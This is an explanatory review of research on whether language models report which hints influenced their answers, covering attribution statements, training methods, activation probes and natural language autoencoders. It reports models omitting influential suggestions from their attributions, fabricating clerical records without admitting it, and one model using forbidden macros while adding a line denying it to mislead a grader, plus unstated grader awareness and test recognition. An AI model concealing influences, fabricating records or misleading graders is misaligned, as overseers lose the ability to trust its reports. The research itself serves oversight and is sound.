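In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven leading models on 1,708 questions, about half of them trivia and the rest about common misconceptions. They gave each model every question with a correct suggestion and again with a wrong one, worded as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The suggestions seldom influenced the answer. Depending on the model, wrong ones did so 0.6% to 5.9% of the time on trivia and 3.1% to 11.8% on misconceptions. That still left 126 to 396 influential cases per model.

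Nine of the eleven models credited the user in only 1% to 31% of the influential cases. The table shows five of those nine, along with the other two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
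| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

GPT-5 mini was almost as likely to credit a suggestion that had not changed its answer as one that had. It omitted 29% of influential suggestions and falsely credited 65% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 1 − (0.29 + 0.65) ÷ 2, or 0.53. It looks like the most candid model if one reads only the first column.

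Claude Opus 5.5 has nearly the same score for a different reason. It was about five times as likely to credit a suggestion that had mattered as one that hadn't, so its rare admissions are some evidence of influence. But it wrote nothing about the suggestion in 90% of the cases where the suggestion had mattered and 98% of the others. Seeing "RELIED ON: none" therefore gives a reader almost no more reason than before to think the suggestion made no difference.

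Zhou and colleagues checked the full text of a sample of answers and found that the models had disclosed the influence elsewhere in their replies in at most 3% of influential cases. More often, a model mentioned the suggestion without saying that it had affected the answer, as in "Norway (which you mentioned)". But the companies do not reveal these models' full reasoning, so some of the models may have acknowledged the influence there.

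A model could also be good at crediting one kind of hint and bad at crediting another. In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues put an answer key in the system prompt, the developer's opening instructions to the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the key in 92% of the cases where it influenced the answer and almost never in the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.96. It had credited influential user suggestions only 8% of the time. Since it could usually tell when the key had influenced it, a general inability to detect influences probably doesn't explain why it so rarely credited users. GPT-5 mini never credited the key in the 14 cases where it was influential, but the key came with a note that it was for grading only, so the model may have been treating it as confidential.

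### Stricter instructions and franker reasoning

The vague wording might have caused many of these errors, so Zhou and colleagues wrote a stricter instruction. It told the model to name only information that had changed its answer, and to write "none" if it would have given the same answer anyway, even if it had discussed the suggestion in its reasoning.

Three smaller, openly available models received the stricter instruction. Qwen3-8B improved slightly, to a balanced accuracy of about 0.57, but still credited only about one in five influential suggestions. Qwen3-14B credited most suggestions, including about 45% of those that had made no difference, and did no better than before. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not improve either. Correcting the question helped so little that its earlier vagueness was at most a small part of the problem for these models. The experiment did not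 test the stricter instruction on the frontier models, which may be better at following it.

Another approach is to train a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning. Using a method from earlier work, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which the reasoning included the sentence "The user suggested X, and that suggestion is shaping my answer here" whenever the suggestion had influenced the answer. After training, the model's reasoning acknowledged 80% of influential suggestions and 32% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74. Its final line, however, acknowledged none of the influential suggestions, and its balanced accuracy was 0.50.

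The training might have caused this. The examples kept the model's original final lines, and that line was "none" in 59% of the examples where the suggestion was influential, so the model could have been learning to write "none". When the researchers repeated the training without teaching the model to reproduce that line, its reasoning scored 0.73, and in its final line it credited none of the 52 influential suggestions or the 139 others.

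The acknowledgement in the reasoning was often false, so it may have been partly a phrase learned in training. But it was right often enough to show that some information about the influence was available to the model, yet missing from the line that was supposed to report it.

### Training on the model's own reruns

Zhou and colleagues then trained models directly on the final attribution line, using a method they call CREDIT. They collected a model's answers to questions with suggestions and other supplied information, and used reruns to find which information had influenced the answers. They replaced only the attribution line, leaving the model's reasoning and answer unchanged. If a suggestion was influential, they named it in the new line and added that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise they wrote "none". They then trained each of the three main models on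 about 23,000 to 38,000 corrected examples.

The table shows the results for user suggestions on 105 trivia questions that were not in the training data.

| Model | Omission rate, before and after | False-attribution rate, before and after | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
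| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

To check that the models had learned more than a format, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same lines assigned to the wrong examples. It scored 0.50. On the larger set of questions used for the frontier models, all four models scored between 0.79 and 0.81 after CREDIT training. They scored higher than every frontier model, though none of those had received this training.

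These scores overstate the achievement, because a simple rule also does well. A program that credits the user's suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion has influenced them. But users can already see whether the answer matches, and they can't see whether the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

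Zhou and colleagues looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the matching rule can only score 0.50. After training, Qwen3-8B rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.80, depending on the set of questions. Qwen3-14B reached 0.75 to 0.82, and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model reached 0.69 to 0.74. The trained models could tell much better than chance whether they had needed the suggestion.

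The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of hint. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed to be professors. When the researchers reworded these hints, the gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08. There was almost no gain for an answer key in the system prompt. When the system prompt contained a plain note instead, the trained Qwen3-8B nearly always gave the note's answer, even when that answer was wrong, but credited the note in only 2% of the cases where it had influenced the answer.

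Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting other sources, because it learned to credit either the user or nothing. Its balanced accuracy for search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53, and in one test it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a search result had influenced its answer.

### Knowledge or inference

A trained model might credit suggestions correctly because it was already aware of which ones affected its answers and training taught it to report them. Or it might have learned to infer their influence from signs anyone could see. For example, if a question is obscure and the model's answer matches the one the user suggested, the suggestion probably made the difference. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own behavior through this kind of inference.

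Such signs predict influence fairly well. Zhou and colleagues built a classifier that estimated how likely a suggestion was to have influenced the answer, using only the question and the suggested answer. Given one influential and one non-influential case, both with answers that matched the suggestion, it ranked the influential one higher 78% of the time. Adding the trained model's own attribution line raised this to 87%. So the line contained information that the classifier had missed, but the classifier could do much of the task without any report from the model. A classifier that also knew whether the suggestion was correct reached 91%, and adding the line then raised this by only about 3 points.

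Zhou and colleagues also asked the untrained model whether it knew the answer to the question. If it seemed unsure and then agreed with the user, they predicted that the suggestion had influenced its answer. On the two larger sets of questions, this method scored between 0.56 and 0.66 on answers that agreed with the user, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for the trained models' attribution lines. On the smallest set, the two methods' scores were too close to separate. The trained models were evidently using more than this simple measure of confidence. But the untrained model had to judge whether it knew the answer without reasoning first, whereas the trained models wrote their lines after reasoning at length. That reasoning may have shown how unsure they were, or even that they were deferring to the user.

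The trained Qwen3-8B's mistakes are consistent with it judging whether it could have answered without the information. When its answer agreed with information it hadn't needed, it wrongly credited that information 16% of the time if all four reruns gave the same answer, and 40% if only three did. However, cases with mixed reruns are also harder to label, and a model that did track its influences might also make more mistakes on them.

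Individual omissions can look very different. Asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, the trained Qwen3-8B gave the right answer, Bobby Ewing, in all four reruns. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it agreed, and its reasoning ended by attributing the answer to its own knowledge. Nothing in that text suggests that it recognised the influence. In another case, the metadata supplied a wrong answer to a question about who was assassinated by Ramón Mercader. The model correctly identified the metadata as its source in its reasoning, but its final line was "none", so ignorance can't explain that omission.

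Li and colleagues tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how removing a hint would affect its own answer, and trained a Llama model on the same examples to make the same predictions about Qwen. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time, and Llama's 58.1%. The gap should have been much smaller if both models had relied only on cues available to both, such as how hard a question looks.

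But Qwen could succeed without noticing the hint's influence. It would be easier to ignore the hint, answer the question again, and report whether the new answer was different. Llama could try this too, but it would get its own answers rather than Qwen's. Similarly, a shopper who hadn't noticed the accordion music's effect could say which wine they would have bought in silence by thinking about what they usually buy. Models also don't always do better than others at reporting on themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of behaviours, a different model did just as well.

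*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that trained explanations depend on the model's own answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain the effects of hints on exam questions and, at the same time, to give particular answers to nonsense questions about invented things. The model had no training in explaining the nonsense answers, but its explanations correctly described what would happen to them without the hint 90.5% of the time. A model with the same training in explanation but without the nonsense questions did no better than chance. Nobody could have judged the difficulty of these questions from outside, so the trained model must have drawn on what it had learned to answer. It could still have done this by answering again without the hint. Guo and colleagues say they are not claiming that the model has metacognitive awareness.

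If awareness means having information available to report, a trained model that correctly credits a hint is aware of the hint's influence when it writes the report. That doesn't tell us whether the untrained model was aware of it. The stricter instruction failed, which suggests that the models needed to learn something besides what the researchers wanted, although a strong habit of writing "none" could also explain the failure. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the trained models' reports are accurate. They say that researchers would need influences that nobody could predict from the supplied information to show introspection.

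A model can check whether a hint changed its answer if it has a tool for asking itself the question again without the hint. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving models such a tool, and reports that they mostly fail to estimate what they would have decided without a given piece of information. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a single rerun without the suggestion agreed with the four-run labels at a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is somewhat inflated because the single rerun was one of the four, but it is well above what any trained model achieved by reporting on itself.

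### Recognising an illogical step later

Arcuschin and colleagues asked models about faults in their own reasoning. They collected correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition, and looked for plainly illogical steps that the model had presented as sound. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards.

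To test whether the models realised that these steps were illogical, Arcuschin and colleagues showed each model its own solutions in a fresh session and asked specific questions about each step, including whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a fault in all 13 of its solutions that a human reviewer had confirmed as faulty, DeepSeek R1 in both of its two, and Qwen 72B in only 3 of 10. The researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors.

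These figures need the same check as admissions about hints. Claude also flagged a step in 40 of its 56 other solutions, so flagging all 13 faulty ones is less impressive than it sounds. Each solution had many steps, though, and any one of them could trigger a false alarm. Claude flagged 17 of the 21 faulty steps and only about 7% of the rest, which is far better than guessing. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real faults, because the reviewer looked only at solutions that an earlier automatic check had picked out.

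So Claude could usually recognise a bad step when asked to look for one, but that doesn't show that it recognised the fault while writing the solution. In the fresh session it had the finished argument and a list of pointed questions, but no record of its processing during the first attempt. A student who spots a mistake in last week's homework may well have believed the argument when writing it. The questions were also about whether a step was valid, not why the model took it.

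### Predicting the effect of a missing input

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, reversed the hint question by asking ten models that accept both text and images what they would answer if they had more information. In one task, a model had to list a film's genres from either the plot summary or the poster. The researchers also asked which genres it would list if it had both, and whether the one it had was sufficient. They then gave it both.

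| Task | Median predicted change | Median actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Largest possible flow through a network, from text and a diagram | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is odd or even, from a formula and a graph | 0.0% | 7.4% |

Ten models, four tasks and two possible missing inputs gave 80 combinations. In 78 of them, the answers changed more often than the model had predicted, and in the other two they never changed.

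Part of the gap may come from how the researchers worded the question. Their instructions said that repeating the current answer was the expected response if the missing input would add nothing. When they removed this remark for two of the models, the median predicted change on film genres rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons across four alternative wordings.

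Asking a model to name its future answer may also hide its uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to the poster changing its list, but the change could lead to any of ten other lists. Its current list, at 30%, is still the most likely single outcome, so naming it again is sensible. Asking whether its information is sufficient avoids this problem, but the models still did poorly. For films, the typical model had called its information insufficient in only 13.9% of the cases where the missing input changed its answer. When it called its information insufficient, its answer changed 77.6% of the time, not much more than the 70.1% for all films. The warnings were much better on the driving questions, where the typical model flagged 58.6% of the answers that changed, and every answer it flagged did change.

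A model has no information about a poster it hasn't been given, so these errors are more forgivable than missing the effect of a hint in the prompt. In another part of the study, however, the models had both inputs and still underestimated how often their answers depended on the combination. They predicted what they would have answered with only one input, and their predictions implied that they had needed the plot summary and the poster together for 14.3% of the films. When the researchers ran them on each input separately, neither alone gave the same answer for 38.0%.

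## What internal activations show about an omitted influence

A model that denies following a hint may be guessing, repeating a trained phrase or withholding information, and its words alone often can't show which. Researchers who run the model themselves can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. The model turns each word or word fragment into a list of several thousand numbers, then updates the list in a series of steps called layers before it chooses the next word.

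A trace of the hint in the activations of a model that never mentioned it is far from enough to show that the model knew the hint had influenced it.

### Five claims about a hint

Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "An expert indicates the answer is B", and the model answers B without mentioning the expert. A researcher could make five claims about this, and each needs its own evidence:

- The hint is in the prompt.
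- Someone can decode the hint from the activations, meaning they can tell from the numbers alone that it named B.
- The hint affected the answer.
- The model represents the hint as affecting the answer, so the activations contain the fact that the hint mattered as well as the hint itself.
- The model can report that the hint affected the answer.

A hint can be in a model's prompt even when it can't be decoded from the activations at a particular point. In one experiment, a classifier could hardly tell from the activations halfway through a model's reasoning which option the hint had named, although the model still had access to the hint.

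Decoding a hint from a model's activations doesn't show that the hint affected the answer, because a model can process an expert's opinion and reject it. Similarly, a shopper who dislikes accordion music can hear it clearly without being led to buy French wine.

A factor can also affect an answer without the model representing that it does. A calculator that rounds at every step gives a slightly different result, but stores no record that rounding changed it. Karvonen and colleagues found a possible example in Qwen3-8B, which had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs when that show came first, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. The reason given in the model's reasoning was the show's popularity. The model may have given more weight to early items without any record of doing so.

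Finally, a model may hold information that it can't report. Barez and colleagues cite a related case from earlier research by Jack Lindsey and others. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, which gave the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. It didn't mention the lookup, which had affected the answer, but this doesn't show whether its activations held any record of the method that it could have reported.

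In another of Lindsey's cases, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards, writing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. This is strong evidence that the hint affected the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model represented its derivation as a product of the hint.

### Training a probe to find the hint

A probe is a classifier that predicts a specified fact from a model's activations. To build one, researchers record activations from many runs, label each recording with that fact, and fit a rule that predicts the label from the activations. The simplest rule uses a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers then test the probe on questions they left out of training, to check that it hasn't just memorised the examples.

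*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports probes trained on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The models answered each question from four multiple-choice sets once without a hint and once per option with a hint towards that option. Some hints cited an expert, some put the option in a tag labelled as the correct choice, and others made it look as if the model had already given that answer. As in Zaman and Srivastava's first test, the models always chose the most probable next word.

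The researchers labelled each run by comparing the two answers. For a hint towards B, the labels worked like this:

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated: the hint changed the answer |
| A | A | Resistant: the model ignored the hint |
| B | B | Aligned: the model would have said B anyway |

The models seldom switched to an option that the hint hadn't named, which suggests that most of the changed answers were due to what the hint said rather than an accidental effect of adding text.

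Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded runs with an expert or tag hint if the reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They did not filter the runs with a supposed earlier answer, so some of those may have mentioned it.

Their probe compares a new activation with the labelled ones and predicts from those that are most similar. It measures the similarity of two activations, *x* and *x*′, as

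similarity = exp(−√((*x* − *x*′)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *x*′)) ÷ *L*)

Here *M* sets how much each kind of difference between the activations counts, and *L* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. After each round of fitting, the method changes *M* to emphasise the differences that most affect its predictions. It does this ten times.

At the end of the reasoning, the probes correctly identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in every setting for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. Accuracy for Llama was lower but well above chance.

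Probe accuracy was also high when the model went on to give an answer other than the hinted one, so the hint itself must have left a trace. High accuracy when the model followed the hint would not have shown this, because a probe might have been detecting only the answer the model was about to give. Since the trace was there whether or not the model followed the hint, it is poor evidence that the hint influenced the answer.

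Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked the probe's accuracy through Qwen's reasoning on one set of questions with the expert hint. In one middle layer, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, dropped midway to close to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

This bears on whether a hint acts directly on the final answer as well as through the written reasoning, a question that the transplant experiment by Macar and colleagues left open. Information about the hint was evidently present when the model was about to answer, but the model may have been going back over all the options to choose a letter. The low accuracy in the middle doesn't mean the model had lost the hint, because it could still look back at the prompt.

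### Predicting whether a model will follow a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes to predict whether a hint would change the answer, using activations recorded before the model had written any reasoning. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run in which the hint changed the answer than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. The probes averaged 65% to 82%, depending on the model and on the questions or hint.

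For comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small language model, received the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer, and classified whether the hint had changed the answer. All the runs compared ended in the hinted answer. Probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did much better for Qwen and Gemma and a little better for Llama.

The comparison gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A stronger model can learn a good deal from the text. When Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 some of Qwen3-8B's answers to exam questions, it identified 75% of those that a hint had changed and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The two results aren't directly comparable, because that test included only cases where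 the hint had either a large effect or almost none, which probably made it easier. Still, GPT-5-nano's worse performance than the probes doesn't show that the information was missing from the text.

### Whether the probes found knowledge or doubt

The probes may have detected something as simple as how unsure a model was about the question, since an unsure model is easier to sway. They therefore don't establish that the models "knew" in advance that they would follow the hint.

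In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 four-option questions four times each, with a hint towards a different option each time. The model is sure of its answer to half the questions and never changes it. It is unsure about the other half and always follows the hint.

| | Hint names the answer it would give anyway | Hint names another option |
|---|---|---|
| Sure (50 questions) | 50 runs, answer unchanged | 150 runs, answer unchanged |
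| Unsure (50 questions) | 50 runs, answer unchanged | 150 runs, answer changed |

A probe that detected only doubt would give the same high score to all 150 changed runs and 50 of the 250 unchanged runs, and a low score to the other 200. Counting ties as half, its AUC would be 200 ÷ 250 + ½ × 50 ÷ 250, or 90%. Among the runs that ended in the hinted answer, it would be 75%. Real questions don't divide so neatly, but a probe could do well without detecting anything about the hint.

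If the probe could also tell whether the hint agreed with the answer the model was leaning towards, it would be right every time in this example. The activations would then contain the hint, the model's leaning and its doubt, none of which is the fact that the hint changed the answer.

The researchers' labels determine how the probe combines these pieces. Mirtaheri and Belkin had run every question without the hint, so they knew which answers had changed, and they fitted the probe to those labels. The model never saw them. Likewise, the Iowa researchers could relate sweating to bad decks because they knew which decks were bad, but this didn't mean that the players knew.

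Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features help cause the behaviour. The same doubt applies to the patterns for sycophancy and dishonesty that Hao and colleagues used. Until researchers test the probes on questions about which the model is equally unsure, the results show that hint-following is predictable, but not that the model knew it was following a hint.

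### Turning activations into descriptions

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in words, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. The researchers train both to reduce the error:

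error = average of ‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

The trained reconstructors explained 60% to 80% of the variation between activations. Always returning the average activation would score 0%, and perfect reconstruction would score 100%.

A description can reduce this error without being readable English. In early experiments, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained the describing copy to imitate summaries that Claude had written of the text that produced each activation.

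If a description mentions a hint when nobody asked about one, the question can't have suggested it. The first, broad question in a funnelled debriefing has a similar advantage over a leading question. But the copy that writes the description is itself a language model, and it may add its own guesses.

Many descriptions contain false statements about the text. In one example from Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, but the description placed it at Loyola Chicago and mentioned a student organisation at UC Berkeley. The general subject was right but the details were invented, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found to be typical. They also found that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

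Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones in a short final stage of training. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In both cases, the judge could check statements about the text and its likely continuation, but not statements about the model's unspoken thoughts, which can't be verified by rereading the prompt. A description may therefore be accurate about the text but wrong about the thoughts.

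### Facts the model could not state when asked

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information that the model fails to report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books, and English essays by speakers of nine languages, and asked it to judge the blogger's age group, the book's period, or the essay writer's native language. They then asked the same questions but gave the model only descriptions of its activations at four to eight random points in each document.

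For almost all of the 32 question wordings tested, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the documents. Its activations apparently held information that it didn't use when asked directly.

Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training of the copy that wrote the descriptions, which could have taught it to make inferences that Qwen doesn't. The result is still good evidence that a model can hold information without being able to report it well. But that information was about a document, and the same may not be true of information about what caused the model's own answer.

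Bazzani and Mossing's hint test came closer to that. They showed Qwen 30 exam questions with a black square beside each correct option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. Sometimes Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, so the square had influenced it. In other cases, it gave the same wrong answer either way. The researchers collected 438 cases of each kind and matched them for difficulty, so their test is less likely than Mirtaheri and Belkin's to be detecting only doubt.

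Opus 4.8 then read a description of the activation at the final square and estimated whether the square had influenced Qwen. It had 48 other descriptions, labelled with the right answer, as examples. Opus's accuracy rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of the autoencoder's training and then stopped improving. Redesigned autoencoders that drew on more layers and earlier words didn't raise Opus's accuracy, though their descriptions did better on most other tests.

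Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little more about the influence than the descriptions already reveal. But the activation came from the square, before Qwen had answered. Information about the square's later effects might appear only after that point, so a search there could easily miss it.

In another test, Qwen had clerical tasks it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and it sometimes invented the missing record without admitting it. Some descriptions of the activations behind these invented records contained phrases such as "mock license records". Descriptions for honest records were judged to indicate fabrication only about 1% of the time. So the activations sometimes seem to represent a record as false when the text presents it as genuine. This is closer to withheld knowledge than anything in the hint test, although the results varied widely between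 training runs.

### Unstated thoughts about a grader

Anthropic has used these descriptions to examine models before release. For Claude Opus 4.8, they suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work in training tasks where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the evidence of this unstated awareness preliminary. It says that the model's tendency to reason about grading, along with hints that it recognised tests, appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic still considers both trends worth watching.

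If the descriptions are right, Opus 4.8 had thoughts about a grader that its text left out. This would not show that those thoughts changed any particular answer, let alone that the model represented them as doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a more suggestive case from an audit of Claude Mythos Preview. Despite instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, the model used one and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. According to the descriptions of its activations, this line was a way to mislead a grader. That would explain the line, but it could also be just a plausible guess about odd code.

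Researchers can test whether descriptions capture something that affects behaviour by editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the developer's opening instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though it always gave an odd number without the formula.

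The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activation at that point. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they added a random change.

This is much better evidence than a description alone, because the edit contained no number that the model could have copied. It suggests that a representation of the reward helped to determine the answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The experiment also didn't test whether the model represented the reward as the reason for its choice.

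### Predicting what a change to the prompt would do

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading activations helps identify causes that nobody planted. They ran models on prompts drawn mainly from real conversations and looked for odd behaviour. A Claude agent then edited the prompts to find what caused the behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, giving the wrong range for a random number. When the agent renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 runs.

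The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less. Another model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools:

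- An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural language autoencoder.
- A sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of labelled features.

The table shows the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, with three different models making the predictions.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
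|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers also found no benefit when they studied Qwen3-8B, let the predictor consult the tools more often, or used a model that wrote out its reasoning.

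To see why, they examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit had changed the behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but the descriptions explicitly connected the two for only three claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every word in the conversation, instead of only the words the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

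Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they barely improved the predictor's results over using the conversation alone.

Descriptions that omitted the causal link could also mislead. One prompt asked for a script based on the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and Gemma wrote about the actor's secret charity work. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity story. The description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television programme. Opus took the absence of a stated influence as evidence that there was none, and became more confident that the word didn't matter.

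This happened often enough to affect the totals. With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

### Training on prompt edits transfers to hints

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour. They then tested the models on hints, which the training hadn't targeted. Each hint was either a user's opinion about a moral question or a cue added to an exam question. The table shows how often each model said that removing the hint would change its answer, first when this was true and then when it was false.

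| Model | User's opinion | Exam cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |

The trained Qwen3-8B distinguished the two cases well when the hint was a user's opinion, but still gave many false alarms on the exam questions. The larger model still missed most influences, but was nearly always right when it reported one. The training examples weren't designed around hints, so this transfer is broader than most of what Zhou and colleagues obtained by training on attribution statements.

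The models' correct predictions don't show that they were reading their own activations, since a different model with the same training predicted just as well. Training them to give open explanations was less successful. When asked why it had given its answer, the larger model got somewhat better at crediting the hint only when it had affected the answer, rising from 59% to 68%, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve.

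### Whether the knowledge is absent or the tools miss it

The results from the probes and the descriptions contradict each other less than they seem to. The activations could contain a hint, a leaning towards another answer and some doubt. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn that this combination usually precedes a changed answer. A description can include all three but omit that the hint changed the answer, because the model may not represent that fact.

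Karvonen and colleagues think activations may be inherently incomplete as evidence of causes. An influence occurs as one set of activations produces the next, and the model needn't record it. To find it, researchers might have to trace the computation, as Lindsey and others did for a model adding 36 and 59.

The tools also miss information that is present. In a blackmail scenario like the one Macar and colleagues used, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often failed to mention this suspicion, even at words right next to the ones that expressed it. Training may contribute to such failures because it rewards descriptions that help reconstruct an activation, and a fact that matters to an auditor may help little with that. So the failure of three tools to find the knowledge doesn't yet show that it is absent.

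Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictor alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Researchers who want to know what a model represents don't need this restriction.

Researchers could start with two runs in which a model sees the same question and hint and gives the same answer, but only one run depended on the hint. A model that samples its words could produce such a pair, though the researchers would need to restart each run from several points without the hint to tell which was which. They could then copy activations from the run that depended on the hint into the other and ask the model, "If the hint were removed, would your answer change?" If its reply changed from no to yes while its answer to the original question and its memory of the hint stayed the same, the copied activations would probably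 contain something the model uses to report influence.

They would also have to check whether the reply depends on the model's uncertainty. In a separate run, they could alter only the activations that indicate how sure the model is. If this changed the reply just as much, the model would probably be inferring the influence from its uncertainty, which is useful but less direct than having a record of it. They could also make a random change of the same size to test whether any disturbance has this effect.

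This experiment requires a model whose replies about hints are already informative. An untrained Qwen3-8B would be a poor subject because it answers yes almost every time. A trained model would be better, but the training might have created the representation that the researchers found.

If researchers found no record in a model's activations that a hint had changed its answer, they would face the same problem as psychologists with a null result on an awareness test: the method may have missed something that was there. They could reduce this problem by first training a model to keep such a record and confirming, by altering the record, that the model's reports depend on it. They could then check whether their tools find it. If the tools found the planted record reliably, failing to find one in an ordinary model would be much better evidence that it wasn't there.
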